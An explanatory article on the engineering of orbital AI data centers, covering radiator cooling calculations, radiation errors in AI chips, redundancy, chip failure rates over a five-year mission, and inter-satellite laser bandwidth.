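A vacuum insulates, which is why a vacuum flask keeps coffee hot, so computers in orbit would not cool easily even though space is cold. In Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026), Ariel Ekblaw, a co-founder of Rendezvous Robotics, called the servers in an orbital data center "little volcanoes" and said it was really hard to get the heat off them.

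SpaceX presents the same physics as an advantage. It says on its Starmind page that heat "radiates freely" into space, so the satellites need no chillers, cooling towers or fans and use about a tenth as much power for cooling as a data center on the ground. That is plausible because a radiator needs electricity only for its pumps. But it also needs a large surface, which a rocket has to lift.

### How much heat a surface can shed

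The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the amount of heat that a surface radiates:

power = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × area × temperature⁴

Power is in watts and area is in square meters. Emissivity measures how well the surface radiates, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect emitter. Good radiators reach about 0.9. The number 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ is a constant of nature. Temperature is in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), so 60°C is 333 kelvins.

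The heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a slightly warmer radiator sheds much more heat. At an emissivity of 0.9, a square meter radiates about 377 watts at 20°C, 629 at 60°C and 989 at 100°C.

The radiator figure in Patel's mass budget, 320 watts per kilogram, comes from this law. He assumed that the chips run at 90°C and that the heat loses 30 degrees on its way through pipes and fluid, which leaves the radiator at 60°C. With an emissivity of 0.92, the sum is:

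0.92 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 1 m² × 333⁴ = about 640 W

640 W ÷ 2 kg = 320 W per kg

He estimates 2 kg for each square meter of radiating surface. A satellite with 120 kW of chips would need about 188 square meters of surface, or a 94-square-meter panel that radiates from both sides.

Patel's figure assumes that the radiator faces only cold space. In low Earth orbit, it also absorbs heat from the Earth, sunlight that the Earth reflects, and heat from the satellite's own parts. Turyshev reduces the radiated heat by 15% because part of the radiator's view is blocked, then subtracts the heat it absorbs. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) does the same calculation for a radiator at 77°C, which emits about 650 watts per square meter and absorbs 150. The net 500 watts is less than Patel's 640, although the radiator is 17 degrees hotter.

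The heat that radiators absorb depends heavily on how the satellite points them. In a dawn-dusk orbit, they can always stay edge-on to the Sun. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) calculates that Earth's infrared light would add only about 34 watts per square meter to the back of a Sun-facing panel at an altitude of 600 km. The calculation assumes nearly ideal conditions, so a real radiator would probably absorb more.

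### Pueyo's satellite without radiators

Pueyo left out separate radiators because of a simple heat balance. A solar panel in orbit reflects a little less than 10% of the sunlight that hits it, so it absorbs about 1,225 watts per square meter. To hold a steady temperature, it has to radiate the same amount from its front and back together:

1,225 W = 2 × 0.88 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 1 m² × temperature⁴

temperature = about 333 kelvins, or 60°C

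The 0.88 is the emissivity his answer implies. The chips do not appear in the equation because they add no energy. The panel turns about 272 of its 1,225 watts into electricity and the chips turn that electricity into heat, so the total heat is still 1,225 watts. If the heat from the chips spreads evenly back over the panel, the satellite gets no hotter than a black sheet in the same sunlight.

Pueyo calls this balance "a bit idealized" because it leaves out heat from the Earth. If both faces absorbed the 34 watts that Gaalema and colleagues calculate, the panel would settle at about 64°C. Pueyo suggests a long, narrow satellite with a shade on the end nearest the Earth to reduce this heat.

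Separate radiators for the chips would also let the solar panels run cooler and so produce more electricity. The panels would then have to shed only 953 watts per square meter and would settle near 40°C. In a comparison by Gaalema and colleagues, thin silicon cells convert about 20% of sunlight at 25°C and 15.5% at 85°C. If efficiency falls linearly between those temperatures, panels at 40°C would produce about 9% more electricity than panels at 60°C.

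The biggest omission is how heat gets from the chip to the panel. One of Nvidia's Rubin chips draws up to 1,800 watts, as much as 6.6 square meters of Pueyo's panel produces. The heat has to spread back over that same area from a source about the size of a hand. According to Pueyo, Musk thinks the chips should run at 97°C, which would make them 37 degrees hotter than the panel. To conduct the heat across the panel with that temperature difference, a plain aluminum sheet would have to be roughly 10 cm thick. It would weigh about 270 kg per square meter, while Pueyo allows 1 kg or less per square meter for the panel itself.

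The satellite needs something that moves heat better than metal, such as pipes full of fluid. Pueyo acknowledges that this will add weight, but he expects the increase to be small. He leaves open whether the chips would shed their heat through the panels or through their own radiators.

### Pumps, punctures and a one-minute margin

A liquid loop can carry far more heat than a metal sheet. If water warms by 10 degrees as it passes the chips, a flow of about 2.9 kg per second can remove 120 kW. A smaller temperature rise would keep the chips cooler, but the pumps would have to move more water. Turyshev points out that the pressure needed also rises with the flow, so pump power can grow faster than the flow.

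If a cooling loop fails, the chips heat up quickly. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* gives the example of a 25 kg computer module that still draws 5 kW after losing its coolant. It warms by 0.4 degrees per second, so a safety margin of 25 degrees lasts about a minute. The satellite's own hardware has to cut the power, because commands from the ground could come too late.

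Tiny meteoroids and debris can puncture a coolant loop, and a bigger radiator is easier to hit. Turyshev models the punctures as random events whose expected number grows with the radiator's area and its time in orbit. If a 110-square-meter radiator had a 99% chance of finishing its mission without a puncture, a 2,500-square-meter radiator, the size he calculates for a megawatt of computing, would have about an 80% chance. Designers can divide the radiator into sections and close off a damaged one, but the extra valves and pipes add weight.

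On 1 December 2026, Nvidia and SpaceX announced Kyber Galaxy, an enclosure for 72 Rubin chips in orbit. Nvidia aims to make it a third of the mass and volume of the equivalent ground rack, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026). That would make the satellite lighter, but chips that draw the same power give off the same heat and need the same radiators.

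### AI1 and the 10,000 satellites

According to Tom's Hardware, AI1's radiators are separate from its solar panels, cover up to 110 square meters, and have backup pumping loops and micrometeoroid shielding. Keeping them separate means the coolant has to reach 110 square meters instead of the 600 that the panels cover, and the panels stay cooler. TechSpot considers ammonia a more likely coolant than water.

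SpaceX has not published the radiators' temperature, but the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives an estimate. If 110 square meters were the whole radiating surface, it would have to reach about 109°C to shed 120 kW. That is above the 105°C limit for Nvidia's chips, so the figure almost certainly describes panels that radiate from both sides. The table assumes 220 square meters of surface and an emissivity of 0.9:

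| Heat to shed | Radiator faces only cold space | With Turyshev's allowances |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kW (average, June design) | 48°C | 83°C |
| 150 kW (peak, June design) | 67°C | 99°C |
| 175 kW (average, September) | 80°C | 111°C |
| 250 kW (peak, September) | 113°C | 142°C |

The June design works if the radiators stay edge-on to the Sun and absorb little heat from the Earth. With Turyshev's allowances, a 90°C chip would be 7 degrees warmer than the radiator at average power, compared with the 30 degrees Patel assumed.

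The last two rows use higher figures from SpaceX's page, which by September listed 175 kW of average computing power and 250 kW at peak, according to a news item on Webull. These figures fit Jin's October report of larger solar panels. Unless SpaceX has enlarged the radiators too, the chips would have to run very hot even at average power. Short peaks are easier to handle because the coolant and metal can absorb some heat and release it later.

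Musk dismissed these doubts at an event in Austin on 21 March, where he showed a 100 kW forerunner of AI1. He complained of a "bizarre debate about radiators in space", according to SpaceNews' *SpaceX offers details on orbital data center satellites*. "It's safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space," he added, citing its 10,000 satellites in orbit.

He is right that SpaceX has a lot of practice, but each satellite has to shed only its own heat, so having many satellites is little evidence that one could shed 120 kW. The most powerful Starlink, the V3, did not fly until September, six months after Musk spoke. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that its panels produce about 60 kW in sunlight. If a V3 is in sunlight 60% of the time, like most Starlinks, it averages no more than 36 kW. An AI1 would have to shed more than three times as much, around the clock. SpaceX says AI1 borrows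 heavily from the V3's cooling system, so the 52 V3s it launched in the autumn are better evidence than the 10,000 older satellites, though they run at much lower power than an AI1 would.

Skeptics usually point to the International Space Station for comparison. Its main cooling system sheds about 70 kW from 422 square meters of radiator and cost up to $500 million, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Tom's Hardware. AI1 would shed 1.7 times as much heat from about a quarter of the area. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI1, because keeping the station's crew comfortable requires much colder coolant than chips need. A surface at 5°C radiates only about half as much heat as one at 60°C.

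### Panels that cool their own chips

Gaalema and colleagues at the University of Austin have a design similar to Pueyo's idea. They divide the satellite into panels about 1.7 meters square, each with solar cells on the front, a radiator on the back and 1 kW of chips in between, so heat never has to travel more than about a meter.

The back of each panel is a vapor chamber, a flat sealed box holding a little water at very low pressure. The water boils next to the chips, and the vapor spreads to cooler parts of the box and condenses. A mesh wicks the liquid back toward the chips, so no pumps are needed. By a rough analysis, the chips would be only five to seven degrees warmer than the radiator.

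Pueyo's heat balance uses one temperature for the whole panel. This design puts a vacuum gap between the front and back so that the chips can stay much cooler than the solar cells. Of the 1,361 watts of sunlight on each square meter, the cells absorb about 1,116 and turn 367 of those into electricity for the chips. About 80 watts of heat leak through to the back, and the front radiates the remaining 669 at 66°C. The back must radiate the 367 watts from the chips, the 80-watt leak and about 12 watts from the Earth. It can do so at 35°C, which keeps the chips near 41°C.

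| Part of the panel | Mass per square meter |
|---|---|
| Solar cells and wiring | 0.52 kg |
| Chips, shielding and data links | 0.23 kg |
| Radiator, including the panel's structure | 2.40 kg |
| Total | 3.15 kg |

The radiator makes up three-quarters of the weight, but it also supports the solar cells, so they need no separate frame. Gaalema and colleagues estimate 112 kW of computing per ton for a 150-ton satellite that fills one Starship and unrolls to 2.2 km. They use an area of 45,000 square meters, but their 16,600 panels of 2.9 square meters each add up to about 48,000. The larger area would reduce the result to about 104 kW per ton, still well above AI1's 70.

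The design in this calculation needs parts that mostly do not exist yet, including custom chips, a new type of very thin solar cell, and a vapor chamber that survives the drop in air pressure during launch. AI1's pumped loops are heavier and can leak, but engineers have used such loops in space for decades.

*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025), from a University of Pennsylvania group, describes a string of small computers, each with its own pumped water loop. A radiator measuring about 2 by 3 meters and weighing about 5 kg would shed 2 kW of heat and keep the electronics at about 80°C. The water would also help shield the chips from radiation.

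### What running hotter gains and costs

Hotter radiators can be smaller, so SpaceX wants chips that tolerate more heat. The D3, a chip it plans to build with Tesla for use in space, will run hotter to save radiator mass, according to steve.blog's *terafab launch on the moon* (2026).

Raising the temperature of Turyshev's radiator from 77°C to 127°C would increase the heat it gets rid of from 500 to about 960 watts per square meter and cut its mass from 12.5 to 6.5 tons per megawatt of computing. But today's chips cannot run anywhere near that hot. Raising Patel's chips from 90°C to Musk's 97°C, with the same 30-degree drop between chip and radiator, would shrink the radiator by only 8%.

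Hot chips also waste more electricity and run more slowly. Gaalema and colleagues estimated this effect for the Rubin chip by extrapolating from its published performance with 45°C coolant, so the estimates in the other rows still need testing. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that a model produces at each step.

| Radiator | Chip | Clock speed | Energy per token | Radiator area for the same output |
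|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45°C | 90°C | 2.38 GHz | 0.213 J | 100 |
| 60°C | 105°C | 2.05 GHz | 0.274 J | 107 |
| 80°C, with better heat transport | 105°C | 2.05 GHz | 0.274 J | 85 |

The last column is calculated from their figures. Raising the radiator from 45°C to 60°C lets each square meter shed 20% more heat, but the chips produce 29% more heat per token, so the satellite would need a slightly larger radiator to do the same work. The 80°C radiator does better than the 60°C one because it runs closer to the temperature of the chips, which are no hotter than in the 60°C case. With today's chips, then, improving heat transport would help more than running the chips hotter. A chip designed to run hot, as the D3 is meant to be, might lose less speed.

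Running chips slower is also expensive, because an operator would need 16% more of them at 2.05 GHz than at 2.38 GHz. That adds about $4 billion to Forethought's estimate of $25.6 billion for a gigawatt of computers. Launching all of Turyshev's radiators for the same gigawatt would cost $1.25 billion at $100 per kilogram, so running hotter makes the most sense while launches are expensive.

Heat may also shorten the chips' lives. Turyshev says that to stay efficient and last, fast processors need to run well below the temperature that would destroy them. He does not estimate how much each extra degree shortens their lives, but a small loss would cancel the savings from a smaller radiator. Cutting the radiator by 8% saves about a ton per megawatt, or $100,000 at $100 per kilogram. If the computers cost $25.6 million per megawatt and last five years, losing one week of service costs about as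 much.

### Weight and price

Whether heat is a barrier or just another cost depends on how light a radiator can be. The estimates differ widely:

| Radiator | Heat shed per kilogram |
|---|---|
| International Space Station | About 13 W |
| Turyshev | 100 W |
| Forethought's range for new designs | 170–360 W |
| Patel | 320 W |
| Tether design | 400 W |

AI1's design would not be feasible with radiators like the space station's, because it would need more than 9 tons of them, over four times the mass SpaceX's figures imply for the whole satellite. At Turyshev's figure of 100 watts per kilogram, the radiators would weigh 1.2 tons and leave at most 0.9 tons for everything else, so AI1 would probably miss its target of 70 kW per ton.

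Forethought calls the cooling problem "more tractable than commonly assumed". It expects lightweight carbon-fiber panels with special coatings to reach its range. AI1's radiators would then weigh 330 to 710 kg. Pueyo estimates that 72 chips and their equipment cost roughly $4 million. Launching the radiators would cost $33,000 to $71,000 at $100 per kilogram, or less than 2% of that amount, and $500,000 to $1.1 million at today's $1,500 per kilogram, or 12 to 26%.

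On those figures, getting rid of heat adds weight and cost but does not make orbital data centers unworkable. The figures depend on radiators at least 13 times lighter per watt than the space station's, and Forethought notes that nobody has yet used such radiators at the size an orbital data center needs.

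## Radiation, broken chips and the lack of repair

When a chip fails in a data center on the ground, a technician replaces it. Technicians can't reach a satellite, so its chips have to keep working for years in much more radiation than they would receive on Earth.

Radiation harms chips both gradually and suddenly. Charged particles leave electric charge in a chip's insulating layers, and over the years the buildup degrades the chip until it stops working. Engineers track this damage as the total ionizing dose, measured in rad. A single particle can also cause a sudden error, even on a chip's first day. It may flip a stored 0 to a 1, crash the computer until it restarts, or cause a latchup, a kind of short circuit that can burn out the chip unless something cuts the power first.

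Some manufacturers sell chips that resist radiation, and Starlink satellites carry at least two models. But these chips are expensive, slow and several generations behind, so van Berkel rules them out for AI computing. SpaceX, Google and Starcloud all plan to fly AI chips originally made for use on the ground.

### Google's proton-beam test

Google published the first radiation test of a modern AI chip in 2025. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put Google's Trillium TPU (tensor processing unit) and the server that controls it in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. They left the heatsinks on so the chip could run at full power, and aimed the beam from below, through the metal chassis, a second heatsink and the circuit board. During the exposure, the chip ran memory tests, heavy calculations and a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots.

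They estimated that a chip in a low sun-synchronous orbit would absorb about 150 rad a year behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminum, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. Their beam delivered between 2 and 1,000 rad a minute, so a chip would receive its five-year dose in 45 seconds at the highest rate and about six hours at the lowest.

The chip's high-bandwidth memory was most sensitive to the dose and began to show irregularities after 2,000 rad, nearly three times the five-year dose. All other tests still ran correctly at 15,000 rad, 20 times the five-year dose, although only one chip received that much. Google saw no permanent failure that it could attribute to the dose.

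Sudden errors were much more common. The table converts Google's error rates into yearly rates at 150 rad a year. The last column applies them to an AI1 satellite, which will carry about 72 Nvidia AI chips, according to Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project*. The computer Nvidia and SpaceX designed for it also has 36 ordinary processors, Faisal (2026) reported in *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit*.

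| Error | Dose per error | Errors per chip per year | On a 72-chip satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result without any warning | About 17 rad | 8.8 | One every 14 hours |
| Memory error that the chip detects but cannot correct | 44 rad | 3.4 | One every 36 hours |
| Crash of an AI chip | 5,000 rad | 0.03 | Two a year |
| Crash of an ordinary processor or its memory | 450 rad (processor), 400 rad (memory) | 0.7 | One every two weeks |

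The figures for the satellite are rough because Nvidia's Rubin is a different chip with far more memory. On newer chips, each bit is less likely to flip, but there are so many more bits that total errors rise, according to *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which presents an AI chip with built-in redundancy for satellites. A single particle is also more likely to flip several bits at once.

Chips can produce wrong results without any warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google calculates that these errors would affect about one in 3 million inferences if a chip handled one per second, and considers that rate probably acceptable for inference.

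Forethought estimates 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable memory errors per chip per year, while the rate Google measured works out to 3.4, at least 34 times as many. Google's figure is safer to plan with because it comes from a test, though a much accelerated one.

### How much shielding a chip needs

Google's dose of 750 rad depends on its thick shield. Turyshev cites a calculation of about 5,000 rad in five years for a satellite at 600 km behind 3.5 mm of aluminum. At that rate, the memory would in two years reach 2,000 rad, the dose at which Google saw irregularities. The rest of the chip would have a comfortable margin, since 5,000 rad is a third of what Google's most heavily exposed chip survived.

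The dose also rises with altitude. Turyshev gives 12,000 to 20,000 rad over five years at 1,200 km, again behind a few millimeters of aluminum, though he warns these are order-of-magnitude values. Starmind satellites in the highest shells, near 1,000 km, would therefore need more shielding or more radiation-tolerant memory than those at 600 km.

Shielding weighs less than people might expect. A 10 mm sheet of aluminum weighs 27 kg per square meter, so enclosing a one-meter cube would take about 160 kg, or 8 to 10% of AI1's estimated mass. The computer's casing and the rest of the satellite would already provide part of that protection.

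Pueyo cites Google's test as evidence that chips can last five years in space. That conclusion assumes a shield, and he leaves out most of the shielding. He would still shield a few parts, such as the memory, but an AI chip's high-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as its processor, so a shield has to cover both.

### Gaps in the test

The protons in Google's test left the cyclotron at 67 million electronvolts, but the heatsink and circuit board slowed them by varying amounts, so the chip received a spread of lower energies. Collisions in the metal also produced neutrons and gamma rays. Breakthrough Journal is therefore only partly right to object that Google used protons of a single energy, while satellites face many kinds of radiation at many energies.

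The lack of heavier particles in proton tests is a bigger gap. Behind a thick shield, the radiation in orbit comes mainly from fast protons and galactic cosmic rays. Some cosmic rays are heavy atomic nuclei, which can deposit much more energy in one spot than a proton. A proton test can't show how often these nuclei would burn out a chip. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* calls for separate tests of each device, and for circuits that limit the current and restart a computer that has stopped responding.

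Breakthrough Journal also points out that the rest of the satellite's electronics face the same radiation. In Google's tests, the host server crashed more than ten times as often per rad as the AI chip. A satellite could therefore lose more working time to crashes in its ordinary processors than in its AI chips.

### Three copies of everything

Breakthrough Journal claims that an orbital data center would need triple modular redundancy, the most expensive requirement it raises. Three identical systems would do the same work and compare answers, so two good systems could outvote a faulty one. An AI1 that worked this way would get only 40 kW of useful computing from its 120 kW. That would triple the launch cost of each useful watt and probably leave orbital data centers unable to compete with those on the ground.

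Paying that much makes sense for a computer that steers a spacecraft, because one wrong answer could mean losing the vehicle. Most AI work can use cheaper protection, and the right kind depends on the type of error.

Error-correcting memory corrects most bit flips. It stores extra bits alongside the data, which the chip uses to find and correct the changed bit. Forethought says standard codes take about 12.5% more memory, and codes that can repair several flips at once take tens of percent more. Many of Nvidia's chips already have error correction, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

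When the computer detects an error it cannot correct, or crashes, it can go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its work. Turyshev gives a formula for the share of working time this costs:

time lost = saving time ÷ interval + errors per hour × (recovery time + interval ÷ 2)

The last term is there because an error strikes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, and the computer has to repeat the work it did since the last one. The detected errors and crashes in the table come to about 273 a year for one satellite, or 0.031 an hour. Suppose the satellite saves its work every hour, takes a minute to do so and needs ten minutes to recover:

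1/60 + 0.031 × (1/6 + 1/2) = about 4%

The satellite would lose 4% of its working time, compared with two-thirds of its capacity under triple redundancy. It should lose even less during inference, because the model's parameters do not change and the satellite can reload them from a clean copy and repeat the request.

Silent errors are harder to handle because the computer gets no signal to restart. One remedy is lockstep processing, in which two chips do the same calculation and compare results. SiliconANGLE suggested that Nvidia's Space-1 module might support it, because a picture of the module seemed to show two chips. Lockstep doubles the hardware instead of tripling it, and an operator could limit it to jobs in which a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

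SpaceX can also protect different parts of the satellite in different ways. Starlink already uses radiation-hardened chips for some functions, and AI1 could use them for power and steering while ordinary AI chips do the computing. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls for a mix of redundancy, checkpoints, remote recovery and running at reduced capacity after a fault. Triple copies of every chip therefore look unnecessary for inference. It is less clear whether training needs them, because a silent error can enter the model itself, and Google says the effect of such errors on training needs more study.

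### When neural networks tolerate errors

Pueyo thinks AI needs less protection than ordinary software. In a normal calculation, a flipped bit can turn 4,161 into 65 and ruin every later step. He compares querying an AI model to polling millions of people, because each of its billions of parameters adds only a tiny amount to the answer.

This is true of most flips, but not all. Many AI models store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which some bits set a number's size and others its exact value. If the last bit of a parameter of 0.5 flips, the parameter becomes about 0.504, which hardly matters. If the highest size bit flips instead, 0.5 becomes 1.7 × 10³⁸. In Pueyo's poll analogy, this is like one person having more votes than everyone else combined.

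Google's test also shows that the network does not absorb every error. The silent errors occurred while the chip ran complete AI workloads, including the transformer, and some changed the results. Google did not measure how many would have made an answer noticeably worse for a user, so Pueyo may still be right that most would do little harm.

Flips can also hit the circuits that organize the work. *Safe-NEureka* explains that one fault in a chip's scheduler, which hands out tasks, can spread to many of the chip's processing units. In the polling comparison, this is a counting error, which a larger poll would not fix.

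An error during a calculation may spoil only one answer, but a flipped bit in a stored parameter can affect every answer until the satellite reloads the model. Forethought suggests reloading the parameters periodically, which would limit the damage with little overhead.

### Starcloud's H100

In November 2025, Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100, the first data-center AI chip in orbit, on a 60 kg satellite called Starcloud-1. The main purpose was to test whether such a chip could run reliably in a vacuum, through radiation and repeated heating and cooling, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*.

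The chip works in orbit. Starcloud says that in December 2025 the satellite became the first to run a version of Google's Gemini and the first spacecraft to train a language model. It trained NanoGPT, a very small model, on the complete works of Shakespeare. The satellite has also processed radar data for Capella Space, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation*. Dina (2026) reported in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* that by August 2026 the company had also demonstrated fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model for a particular use.

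These demonstrations provide little evidence about how long chips last. Even if 9% of chips failed each year, a single H100 would have a 91% chance of surviving its first year, so its survival would be only weak evidence of a low failure rate. Engineers could learn more from it about sudden errors. At Google's rate, a single chip would have about nine silent errors a year, enough for a first check on the proton test if Starcloud publishes a count.

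The satellite also carried an Nvidia A6000, an older type of chip, which failed during the launch. Chips have to survive the shaking of the rocket as well as the radiation in orbit.

More evidence will come later than Starcloud planned. In March, the company expected to launch Starcloud-2, a satellite with several AI chips, in October 2026. By August, it had booked two of these satellites, each with 8 kW of power, on flights in 2027.

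Other computers have been in space for longer. Hewlett Packard Enterprise has tested commercial computers on the International Space Station, and China's Three-Body constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model. Both projects show that ordinary hardware can work in orbit. However, the space station has a crew who can make repairs, and neither project has run a rack of the newest AI chips for five years.

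### Interruptions and dead chips

Radiation in orbit would add to the failures that AI chips already have on the ground. The usual evidence for those failures is Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Patel gives the correct rate, but Breakthrough Journal says operators had to deal with interruptions "every few minutes".

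The essay's phrase would fit a cluster of the same size in orbit much better. At Google's error rates, 16,384 chips would produce a silent error about every 3.6 minutes and an uncorrectable memory error about every nine minutes. If each of these errors stopped a training run, the cluster would hardly have time to recover before the next one. This supports the institute's case against training in orbit.

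An interruption also doesn't always mean a dead chip. A software bug or a network fault can stop a training run, and a restart may fix it, whether the computer is in Texas or in orbit. Counting every interruption as one dead chip gives an upper estimate of the yearly loss:

419 ÷ 16,384 = 2.6% in 54 days

2.6% × 365 ÷ 54 = about 17% a year

Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, which implies about 218 failed chips in the 54 days. That is roughly half of the 419 interruptions, although Forethought describes all of them as hardware failures. If half of the failed chips worked again after a reset, the permanent loss would be about 4.5% a year.

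### Seventy-two chips after five years

Small differences in the yearly loss add up when nobody can replace the chips. The table starts with 72 chips and assumes that the same share of the survivors dies each year:

| Chips lost per year | Still working after five years | Average over the five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 65 | 68 |
| 5% | 56 | 64 |
| 9% (Forethought) | 45 | 57 |
| 17% (every interruption a dead chip) | 28 | 47 |

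At 9% a year, the satellite would have lost 38% of its chips by the end of its five-year life. Forethought allows for this by adding 38% to the cost of the launch and the other hardware. That probably overstates the extra cost, because the chips fail gradually and the average loss over the five years is only 20%. To deliver the same total computing, SpaceX would need about 25% more satellites. Turyshev's formula for the effect of failures gives a similar answer, 27%, for a loss of 10% a year.

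The average loss could understate the effect, because a large model may need most of the linked chips at once. If an operator runs a model that needs 64 of the 72 chips and keeps eight as spares, losing 9% a year would use up the spares in about 15 months. After that, the satellite could no longer run that model, but it could still run smaller ones.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the simplest solution is to launch extra chips. If 9% failed each year, SpaceX would have to launch about 115 chips to have 72 working after five years. The spares would add weight and cost, but they would need no extra solar panels or radiators if they stayed off until other chips failed.

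Patel thinks repair may have to wait for robots such as Tesla's Optimus. The computers would have to change too, because manufacturers generally do not design commercial processors for a robot to connect and disconnect repeatedly.

A broken pump, thruster or power supply could disable a satellite even if all its chips still worked. Turyshev combines these risks with those from radiation and debris, and finds that the penalty rises to 58% if 20% of satellites fail each year. Small satellites limit the damage from each failure, since a gigawatt of AI1s would lose only about 0.01% of its capacity when one satellite failed.

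However, thousands of identical satellites can share the same fault. If a bad software update or a design flaw had a 5% chance each year of disabling a fifth of the fleet, it would raise the expected yearly loss by one percentage point. A ground operator could send people to fix the affected machines, while SpaceX would have to fix them by radio or launch replacements.

### Testing on the ground first

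Musk proposes to address the repair problem by finding weak chips before launch. "There's infant mortality, which you can obviously iron out on the ground," he told Patel, using the engineers' term for failures early in a product's life. He doesn't think servicing is an issue for the chips that pass.

Such testing should prevent some of the kinds of failures seen in Meta's data. Nvidia's H100 was still fairly new when Meta trained Llama 3, so some of the chips that failed may have had defects that longer testing would have caught. But for SpaceX to have 90% of its chips working after five years without repair, testing would have to cut losses to about 2% a year, less than a quarter of Forethought's rate.

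Ground tests also take place before the chips are exposed to launch and radiation. A chip could pass hundreds of hours of testing and then break during launch, as Starcloud's A6000 did. SpaceX could shake the finished computers beforehand to find weak connections, but testing can't stop a particle from causing a latchup three years later.

Orbit may help chips in other ways. Forethought notes that they would face no dust or humidity, and that constant sunlight would keep their temperature steadier than in orbits that pass through Earth's shadow. It considers the net effect uncertain. Pueyo expects chips that tolerate more heat to fail less often, though SpaceX may use that tolerance to run them hotter.

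Newer failure data would help settle how much testing can achieve. In May 2026, Forethought still relied on Meta's 2024 figures. xAI runs some of the world's largest groups of AI chips, so Musk probably has better data than his critics, but he gave Patel no failure rate.

Nvidia and SpaceX have since adapted the hardware. Faisal reports that their Kyber Galaxy computer tolerates radiation, can recover from bit flips and has no cables. This should leave fewer connections for a launch to shake loose. The computer weighs about half a metric ton, and its first flight will be the first test of a full 72-chip machine in orbit.

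### Old chips that still work

Estimates of how long an AI chip remains useful differ partly because they measure different things. Breakthrough Journal's estimate of two to three years reflects wear from training, while Pueyo's estimate of five years is an average for chips that have passed their tests.

The shorter estimate is hard to reconcile with Meta's results. If chips failed at random after an average of two to three years, a company would lose 28 to 39% of them a year. Meta's run implies an annual failure rate of no more than 17%, even if every interruption is counted as a failed chip. A 54-day run can't rule out wear that begins later, but companies probably replace many chips after two or three years because better ones are available, rather than because the old ones have failed.

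If chips failed at random, Pueyo's five-year average lifespan would leave only about 26 of 72 working after five years, slightly fewer than in the worst row of the table. His satellite would do much better if nearly all of its chips lasted about five years and then wore out together, but the average alone doesn't show which pattern to expect.

A satellite also keeps its original chips for as long as it flies. An AI1 that launched with Rubin chips at the end of 2027 and lasted five years would still be using them in late 2032. Turyshev includes this in his formula by assuming that new chips do 20% more work per watt each year. If 10% of satellites fail each year, he finds that an operator would need 1.93 times as much capacity as with satellites that never failed and always had the newest chips. If new chips did not improve, the figure would be 1.27.

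Most of that increase would affect ground data centers too, because their chips also become outdated. By the same formula, a ground operator that repaired every failure but kept the same chips for five years would need 1.58 times the ideal capacity, and an orbital operator would need only about 22% more than that. If the ground operator installed new chips halfway through, it would need 1.27 times the ideal capacity, and the orbital operator would need 52% more. But the ground operator would have to buy a second set of chips.

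SpaceX would need roughly twice as many launches if it replaced its satellites every two or three years, instead of every five, to get newer chips. Keeping each satellite for five years gets more use out of each launch, but the older chips use more electricity for each answer. Electricity from panels already in orbit costs almost nothing, so an old chip could still be worth running there after a ground operator would have retired it.

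Software is easier to replace. Li and colleagues describe SateLight, a system on the Chinese satellite BUPT-2 that sends only the changed parts of a program. It cut update transmission time by 57% on average, and every update arrived correctly. An AI1 could therefore receive new models throughout its life. Newer models often do more with the same computing power, so its output could improve even as its chips aged.

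## Latency, bandwidth and which AI work suits orbit

Each AI1 satellite would carry about one rack of chips. The share of AI work that could move to orbit therefore depends on what one rack can do alone and how quickly satellites can exchange data when a job needs many racks.

### Why training needs thousands of linked racks

Companies train large models on thousands of racks at once. In data parallelism, the method van Berkel analyzes, each rack holds a full copy of the model and uses its own share of the text to calculate a gradient, a list of small corrections to the model's parameters. The racks must average their gradients before the next step so that their copies stay identical. This exchange, called an all-reduce, happens at every step of a run that can last months. Even on the ground, communication takes 20 to 50% of the training time for GPT-3, an older language model, according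 to estimates van Berkel cites.

Inference needs much less communication than training because each request is independent. Van Berkel estimates that a handful of racks could run eight copies of a trillion-parameter model, which suggests that one copy fits in a single rack. If so, the rack's memory speed limits how fast inference runs, and links to other racks hardly matter.

### Lasers and cables

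Patel compared the speeds of single links. Starlink's lasers carry about 100 gigabits per second (Gbps), links between servers on the ground carry 400 Gbps, and Google thinks short-range lasers could carry 10,000 Gbps, or 10 terabits per second (Tbps). He concluded that the gap between orbit and the ground was smaller than people might expect. But a ground rack has many links, while a satellite has only a few lasers. Van Berkel's model assumes faster ground links than Patel does, and 72 of them per rack:

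| | Speed per link | Links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite with Starlink lasers | 100 Gbps | 4–6 | 0.4–0.6 Tbps |
| Ground rack | 800 Gbps | 72 | 58 Tbps |
| Satellite with Google's proposed lasers | 10 Tbps | 4–6 | 40–60 Tbps |

Starlink's lasers are improving. The data center vendor Introl lists 200 Gbps per link for current satellites and 1 Tbps for the V3.

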